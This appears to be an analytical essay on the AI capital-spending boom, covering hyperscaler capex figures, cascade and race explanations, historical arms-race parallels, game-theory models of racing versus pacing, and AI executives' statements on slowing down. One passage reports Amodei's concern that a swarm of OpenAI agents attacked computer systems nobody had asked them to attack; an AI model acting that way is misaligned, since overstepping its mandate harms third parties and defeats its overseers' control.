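Musk's reasons for founding xAI in mid-2023 are harder to document. In a Fox News interview that April, he described plans for a "truth-seeking" alternative to the models of OpenAI and Google. He had written in 2016 that no single company or person should control AI, and by 2023 the companies he objected to included OpenAI, whose board he had left in 2018. His stated motive is therefore close to Altman's in 2015. The timing also fits a reaction to ChatGPT's success, which showed potential founders and investors all at once that people wanted such products.

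Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has more recently begun to build its own data centre capacity. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes a share-offering document in which Anthropic attributes this to a shortage of computing power and a wish to depend less on its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The suppliers' behaviour pushed Anthropic into the same kind of spending, but this differs from imitation because Anthropic could have reached the decision even if it thought their investments were unwise.

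### What the companies have spent

Wachter and Wachter compiled capital expenditure figures for the five companies that account for most AI infrastructure. Their 2026 figures come mainly from forecasts the companies made earlier in the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives guidance from late October for all of them except Oracle. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October |
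|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle |

The June forecast for the first four companies was $690 billion, so their plans have grown by $30 billion to $50 billion since then. The comparison is rough because the companies define capital expenditure differently, and Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover years ending in June while its October guidance covers the calendar year. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

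Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023 and began to rise only in 2024, although Google's code red and Microsoft's $10 billion investment both date from the months around ChatGPT's release. Data centres take time to build, and some of the delay may also reflect doubt. In the third quarter of 2026 the first four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Klein also counts Oracle and SpaceX and finds an annual rate of $1 trillion.

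Very few companies have entered frontier model development. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* covers 510 large American companies over ten years and finds that exceptional capital spending is limited to fewer than six of them. The rest saw the same rivals and news, but most could not have afforded to enter and many had no use for a frontier model of their own, so they may have stayed out without doubting the technology. Their absence does show that any influence the early entrants had on others was strong only among companies with cloud businesses, large online audiences or rich backers.

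### Inferring what companies expect from what they spend

Wachter and Wachter use these figures to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has made their industry. They assume that a firm buys chips and data centres until the last dollar just earns its required return. In their model, if AI becomes twice as productive, the firm will want twice as much capital. They can therefore infer the productivity gain that firms believe has occurred from how much capital they build.

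The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and that spending only replaced it, they owned $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, or about 3.95 times that stock. Suppose the companies want to multiply their capital by m. In the first year they must replace a quarter of the old stock and add m − 1 times the old stock, and in each of the next three years they must replace a quarter of the new stock. So 3.95 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m, which makes m about 2.7.

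More than two-fifths of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If the calculation stopped at 2026, m would be about 2. Wachter and Wachter also say that the method identifies what managers believe, and that these beliefs could be wrong.

If the companies were in a cascade, the method would still describe their beliefs correctly, but an observer who treated 2.7 as the combined judgement of five well-informed companies would be too confident in it.

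Defensive spending causes a more serious problem, because a company's investment then no longer reflects how much value it believes AI will create. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will earn 70 in new profit, but will also stop a rival from taking 40 of the company's existing profit. The company gains 10 by building it. The method would value the data centre at 100 or more, although it creates only 70 of new value. If competition had inflated the companies' total spending by half, the ratio in the Bank for International Settlements' contest model, removing the excess would lower the estimate from 2.7 to about 1.9.

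Wachter and Wachter raise this objection themselves. In a winner-takes-all race, firms may invest as if their market shares could add up to more than the whole market. They therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gains range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company that expected to capture the whole market would have to believe in a large gain. This accounts for several companies each expecting to win, but not for the data centre in the example, whose owner is protecting profits it already has.

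The error could also be in the opposite direction, because managers who dislike risk, or who want to keep computing power scarce and expensive, would invest less than their beliefs justify.

### The risks of spending too little and too much

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, and that any excess capacity would be useful elsewhere in the company. Being able to reuse capacity is a reason to build early even for a company with no competitors, since spare servers can run search or video. But the risk of investing too little depends on what Alphabet would lose by being late, and rivals would gain much of what it lost.

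A claim that one mistake is worse than the other is also weak evidence of how confident a company is that demand will be high. If building too little would cost a company five times as much as building too much, it should build whenever the chance of high demand is above one in six. A company could say what Pichai said and still think AI would probably disappoint.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more explicit in a Bloomberg interview the same month. He saw a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but thought they were all acting rationally because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. This is what a participant in a contest would say, and it is hard to reconcile with a cascade, because somebody who enters out of trust in the judgement of those ahead of him has no reason to think that the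 whole group may be spending too much. In September 2025 Zuckerberg repeated the argument with larger numbers, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that the risk on the other side was higher.

Reputational herding explains Zuckerberg's choices poorly. He controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he can keep his job even if he fails alone.

In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, answered a question about the cost of growth by calling AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, as Fitzgerald reports, but did not say what would happen to a company that did so. Amazon is trying to preempt its rivals if customers would otherwise go to another cloud provider, and responding to demand if they would otherwise go without. Amazon expects its cloud business to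 grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which supports the demand explanation, but Jassy was speaking to investors who had just seen disappointing results, so he had good reason to stress demand.

Hood's explanation for Microsoft is easier to check. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that she said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. A company with customers waiting has a reason to build regardless of what its rivals do. Meta offered a different kind of private evidence, a forecast about its own engineering. It acknowledged that its Muse AI system needs a great deal of computing power, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to earn a profit once its revenue has grown. If the forecast is sincere, Meta is acting on its own research.

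All of these statements were public, and the speakers wanted to reassure investors or justify decisions already made. Scott's 2019 email is better evidence than any of them because he wrote it to persuade two colleagues before Microsoft had committed the money.

### Apple's decision to spend less

Apple had the cash to join the others but mostly did not. Its capital expenditure was about $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, less than a fifth of Meta's and about a seventh of Alphabet's. Among the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* gives all but Apple its top score for AI adoption in every year since 2023.

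The choice has had drawbacks. In March 2025 Apple postponed a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the new version. Apple therefore depends on a competitor for an important feature of its phones.

Apple appears to have saved a lot. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple was planning to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $59 billion higher than Apple's, enough to pay that fee for almost 60 years. This comparison overstates Apple's savings, because Meta's data centres also run its advertising business and may earn a good return, and Google could raise its price. But a company that can buy a frontier model from several competing developers doesn't need to build one to offer one to customers.

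Apple's restraint shows that seeing rivals enter was not enough to make a rich technology company follow. A cascade among companies with identical prospects would have drawn in Apple too, unless it had unusually strong evidence of its own. The simpler explanation is that Apple had less to lose, because it earns most of its money from devices that can run anyone's AI. Google's search business and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft are more exposed to a rival with a better model. Defensive entry would produce this difference, but so would independent judgement, because a company that sells computing power can earn more from a new data centre than a company that sells phones can.

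### DeepSeek as a test of fragility

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of the final training run for the model underlying R1 at less than $6 million, excluding research and failed experiments. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion.

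The investors who sold apparently concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. R1 was also a sign that an expensive lead might not last, which was bad news for future profits. In the 1992 model, even modest bad news can stop a cascade, so if the large companies had been spending mainly because they trusted one another's judgement, some should have paused.

None of the companies cut back after Nvidia's share price fell. Meta had announced spending of $60–65 billion for 2025 a few days before the fall, and kept to that plan. Alphabet announced about $75 billion in early February, and Amazon about $100 billion two days later. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, Meta went on to spend $72 billion, Alphabet $91 billion and Amazon $132 billion. The total for all five companies rose by 69% that year, faster than in 2024.

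A contest could produce this result, because a company's best response to a stronger rival may be to spend more. A company that had hoped to win with better algorithms might also decide to rely instead on its greater computing power, which DeepSeek could not match.

But companies judging for themselves could have done the same, because the news was not clearly bad for them. R1 was further evidence that the technology worked. If it made AI cheaper to run, customers might use so much more AI that total demand for computing power rose, as Nadella suggested at the time. Cloud providers could also see their customers' orders, which the investors selling Nvidia's shares could not. Nvidia's share price was back at a record high by that summer.

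The episode is therefore stronger evidence against a fragile cascade than for any one alternative. A more stubborn cascade could have survived R1, since cascades in laboratory experiments often survived contrary evidence. The evidence is also limited because the theory's prediction applies best to companies that had not yet committed, and any that quietly dropped their plans in early 2025 would have left no public trace.

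### The case for independent judgement

The companies had good reasons to invest that did not depend on one another. Even before ChatGPT, AI was improving faster than specialists expected. In 2021, when the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH was about 7%, forecasters working with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that it would rise to about 13% by June 2022. By then a Google model had reached 50%. Anybody who followed such tests could have decided to invest more on that evidence, and Google's researchers would have known the result first.

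Wider forecasts of AI progress moved in the same direction. Wachter and Wachter cite Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median date for artificial general intelligence fell from about 2060 to 2028 over four years. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and forecasters read each other's predictions too. But they show that people with no spending on data centres to justify were also becoming more optimistic.

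Companies that saw strong demand in their own accounts also did not need a rival's example to justify building more. By early February 2023, according to GeekWire, ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and Azure's grew by 48%. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that Nvidia's data centre revenue was $75.2 billion in a single quarter.

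Some of this revenue is less independent than it looks. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 relies partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These orders are real, but the AI developers have to earn or borrow the money for them, so the orders are evidence of the developers' expectations as much as of what final customers will pay. Among those customers, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds higher profit margins at companies that use AI deeply, but no link between adoption and revenue per employee.

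The spending is also consuming the companies' cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a similar projection from the research firm Arete. Profits have held up better, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Alphabet assumes its servers last six years. If they last only four, as Wachter and Wachter assume for AI equipment, their true annual cost is 50% higher.

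Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. They think the large infrastructure companies are well supported by revenue, and worry more about privately held model developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. If they are right, some companies in the boom could be acting on excellent evidence while others follow them without any.

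Investors have become harder to please. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October 2026 results, their worst day in the company's history, and Amazon's dropped about 7%. Both companies had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Google's search business was slowing, so spending was not the only cause. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% on Azure's growth.

These reactions make it unlikely that the largest companies are still spending mainly to please the stock market. Alphabet and Amazon kept their 2026 guidance and said they would spend more in 2027. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, expects demand for chips and data centres to keep the boom going. An opinion piece by Hoffman (2026) is titled *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*. Shareholders have little direct power at Meta or Alphabet, whose founders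 hold a majority of the votes, but lenders may gain some. A Chinese analysis by Long, *From "Prisoner's Dilemma" to "Reflexivity"*, cites Reuters calculations that the five largest spenders will add about $1.57 of capital expenditure for every extra dollar of operating cash flow. They would have to borrow or raise the difference, which they could do only while lenders and investors shared their confidence.

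Companies' future spending will be harder to interpret because they have already committed so much of it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and had a further $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. Much of its spending in 2027 will result from decisions made in earlier years, whatever its directors think of AI by then.

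## Can a mistaken belief about rivals start or sustain a race?

Microsoft's executives worried about Google in 2019 because of results Google had already achieved. Governments and companies can also act because they expect a rival to enter the race, though it may never do so.

A company that enters because it has seen a rival enter may draw the wrong conclusion about the technology, but poor returns would eventually correct it. If the company enters because it expects a rival to do so, it may be wrong about the rival even if it understands the technology perfectly. Only better information about the rival would correct that mistake, and entering can prevent the company from ever getting that information.

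In the earlier example, two companies would both prefer that neither entered, but each enters if it thinks the chance of the other entering is more than one-third. A false rumour that the other is entering can therefore lead one of them to enter. If the other company sees this, it enters too, because staying out would now leave it worse off than entering. The first company then faces the rival it feared and will probably conclude that the rumour was true.

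### The German bomb and the missile gap

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany started a uranium research programme the following year. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that the programme would lead to a bomb. In March 1940 two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that a small amount of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their argument for defensive entry was based entirely on what Germany might do. They had no information that Germany was working on such a weapon, but the underlying science was public. Because no shelter would protect against a German bomb, they reasoned that the best reply would be the threat of a similar one.

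In early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and work continued on a small scale. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build a bomb, expanded greatly that same year. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work. That November an American mission found papers in Strasbourg confirming that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month because of this news, apparently the only scientist to do so. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

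The "missile gap" was the American fear that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957, and by the end of the year American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the estimate was far too high. In September 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had, and the true number may have been as low as four.

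Kennedy's government told the public in October 1961 that the United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the last of them in 1967. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. In 1961 he had no evidence that the Soviet Union meant to build as many missiles as it could, but he thought it prudent to assume so. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States. The American build-up was probably only part of the cause, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

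Both programmes outlasted the beliefs that had helped to start or enlarge them. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project was close to producing a weapon, and the United States was still at war with Japan. With the missiles, the fear shifted from what the Soviet Union had to what it could build, which couldn't be disproved by photographs. These cases suggest that correcting a mistake about a rival may not end a race, even one that the mistake started. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and programmes that governments quietly cancelled after learning the truth attract less attention.

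### How talk of a race might create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. A government that believes it is in a race for dominance feels less secure and invests more. Its rival sees the investment, takes it as a sign of hostile intent and invests more too. Once both are hurrying, they are more likely to neglect safety and less likely to cooperate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore urged AI researchers to challenge this language and describe AI development as a shared project.

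Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces who has used such language since. It draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it extends the 2018 argument but is not an independent check on it. The closest parallel to the German bomb dates from 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

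Other companies cited the rivalry with China for different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir argued for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 campaigners against a Californian bill that would have required safety testing warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

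Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The claim that there is a race is useful to almost any lobbyist because it can support either policy, which may help explain why it spread.

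It is harder to show that the talk changed what governments did. The American defence department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI improved a great deal in those years, and China had published its ambitious national plan in 2017, so officials might have asked for the money without any lobbying. There is also little direct evidence that American talk provokes China. In 2025 the Trump administration published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety measures. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted this effect, but the report is one person's account.

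### Is China racing for the same goal?

An obvious reply is that Chinese competition is real. DeepSeek's R1 had already shown that a Chinese company could compete with OpenAI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's current five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop general AI.

None of this means that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI first. Its most detailed AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. The plan's officials compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, which are useful to every country that adopts them, whoever comes first. Transformer also points out that the government has made no concerted move to centralise control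 of the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. The government owns or shares dozens of AI supercomputers, but these are separate machines, not one very large project.

Chinese developers also spend much less. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency, adoption and robotics.

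However, low spending is ambiguous evidence about a laboratory's aims. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese laboratory that badly wanted to build AGI by using more computing power might be unable to buy enough. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less money. Their strategy might change if the constraint disappeared. Public plans may also leave out military aims.

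China can also threaten American companies without trying to reach AGI. A cheap Chinese model can take customers from OpenAI, and a government may reasonably worry about ordinary military uses of AI. These threats could justify defensive spending without any mistake about China. The evidence is weakest for the more specific belief that the Chinese state is making an all-out effort to reach AGI and gain a decisive advantage. As with Germany in 1940, the scientists are capable and the programme is real, so any mistake is about the programme's size and purpose.

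### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

A race can also continue because each side wrongly believes that the other would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Until both firms stop developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Stopping is permanent, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

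If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point. Past that point, further progress adds too little profit to justify the extra risk, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there can expect its rival to notice and stop too.

This may fail if news of a stop takes time to arrive and each firm suspects that the other would keep going whatever happened. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability each firm gives to the other being rational. Their numerical example describes a very dangerous technology. If one unit of time is a year, a year of racing brings disaster with a probability of 63%. With an average delay of two years before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the outcomes are:

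| Chance each firm gives to the other being rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may both stop at once, or may both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them never stop falls as trust rises; at 50% trust it is at most 4.4% |

In the middle zone, both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan alone.

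Faster news can do harm before it helps. In an example that measures payoffs in years of a firm's current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop now, but only about 1.18 if both race forever, because disaster comes soon. A firm that stops while its rival races on gets 0.74, which is 0.44 less than if it had kept racing. Each firm in this example believes there is a one in twelve chance that the other is rational.

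If news takes three years on average, the firms can plan to stop together today. A firm could break the plan by racing on until it had proof that its rival had stopped. But disaster would probably strike first, so racing on would be worth only 4.6 against a rival that had stopped. Keeping to the plan gains 5.4 if the rival is rational, or 0.45 on average. This is more than the average loss from stopping in vain, which is 0.40, so the firm stops.

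If news takes only one year to arrive, waiting for proof is less dangerous and is worth 6.9. Stopping immediately then gains 3.1 against a rational rival, or 0.26 on average, which is less than the 0.40. So both firms wait for proof that neither provides, and they race until disaster.

If news takes six months, it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow. Against a rational rival, stopping first is worth 6.3 and racing is worth 1.18, so the average gain from stopping is 0.42, slightly more than the loss. Two rational firms are then no longer certain to race forever, but the upper limit on the probability that they do is still 89% in the model. At this level of trust, instant news lowers that limit only to 30%.

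Mistrust therefore does far more than slow news to sustain a race. If each firm were certain that the other was rational, racing forever would be an equilibrium only if news took more than 15 years on average to arrive. But they would keep racing however quickly news arrived if each thought the other had less than about a 4.7% chance of being rational.

A firm's doubts about whether its rival is rational might be entirely mistaken. If two rational firms trust each other too little, both keep racing, so each sees the same behavior it would see from an irrational rival. Neither learns anything from watching the other, just as later firms in a cascade learn nothing from one more entry.

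The percentages depend on the assumptions that the danger is extreme and that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. Greater risk can then prolong the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### When racing and slowing down are both possible

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow, pause and restart their AI development. In the model, safety research advances at a constant speed, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. The firms are "pacing" if they keep level with that research.

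When getting ahead is not very dangerous, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with the safety research cannot keep pacing forever because either could do better by racing, whatever its rival did. When getting ahead is dangerous enough, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Even if its rival never slowed, a firm would gain by slowing briefly while it was in front, because the period of safety would be worth more than the lost lead.

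At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one example, two firms that start level would each expect 16% more profit from pacing together than from racing. But a firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would expect about 1.5% less profit than if it raced too. Each firm does best to match what it expects the other to do, so a false expectation that the other will race is enough to produce a race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast safety research does not always rule out racing.

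Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If firms are pacing at half speed and one can race in secret for a year before its new model becomes public, it gains six months' worth of full-speed progress on its rival. At intermediate risk, firms may keep pacing only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten it. In this later model, earlier disclosure never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could also tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop. Firms in the later model know that their rivals are rational and can speed up again if a rival cheats, so neither has to risk a permanent stop to test the other's intentions.

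### What heads of AI companies say about slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace.

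That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed slower development within nine hours.

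If these statements are sincere, fear of rivals is an important reason the companies move so fast. The statements would also be evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep racing even if the others slowed. The companies would be closer to the middle case of the September model, where better expectations could be enough to change the outcome.

But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others slow down, so a company that meant to keep racing could make the same promise. The September endorsements were also not independent of one another, since the last three men had all read Amodei's essay and Hassabis had seen the others agree. Hassabis had, however, already taken a similar position in January.

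The companies had other reasons to make such statements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. An agreed slowdown could help protect a leader's position, while a company that was behind might hope to use the time to catch up. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that their appeal would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

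Some of the steps that followed demanded more of companies than a statement did. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic by November. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures may help companies trust one another, but a company can accept them all without slowing down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown within days of the endorsements, and Amodei himself warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

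Beliefs about China also limit how far American companies are willing to slow down. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. In November he still rejected a pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Less than a week later, the president turned down calls for cooperation on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). American companies may have more time than they think if China is not trying to reach AGI first, but they could lose their lead in a long slowdown if it is. Neither country has much reason to trust what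 the other says about its intentions.

Spending plans don't show whether the companies meant what they said. Alphabet, where Hassabis is chief scientist, still plans to spend more in 2027, but it committed much of that money earlier, and pacing as Amodei defines it allows companies to keep training models. A company would give better evidence by delaying a finished model, at a visible sacrifice, before its rivals had agreed to anything. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead many times for its mission, but outsiders would need to know what Anthropic lost by each delay and whether the model was otherwise ready for release.
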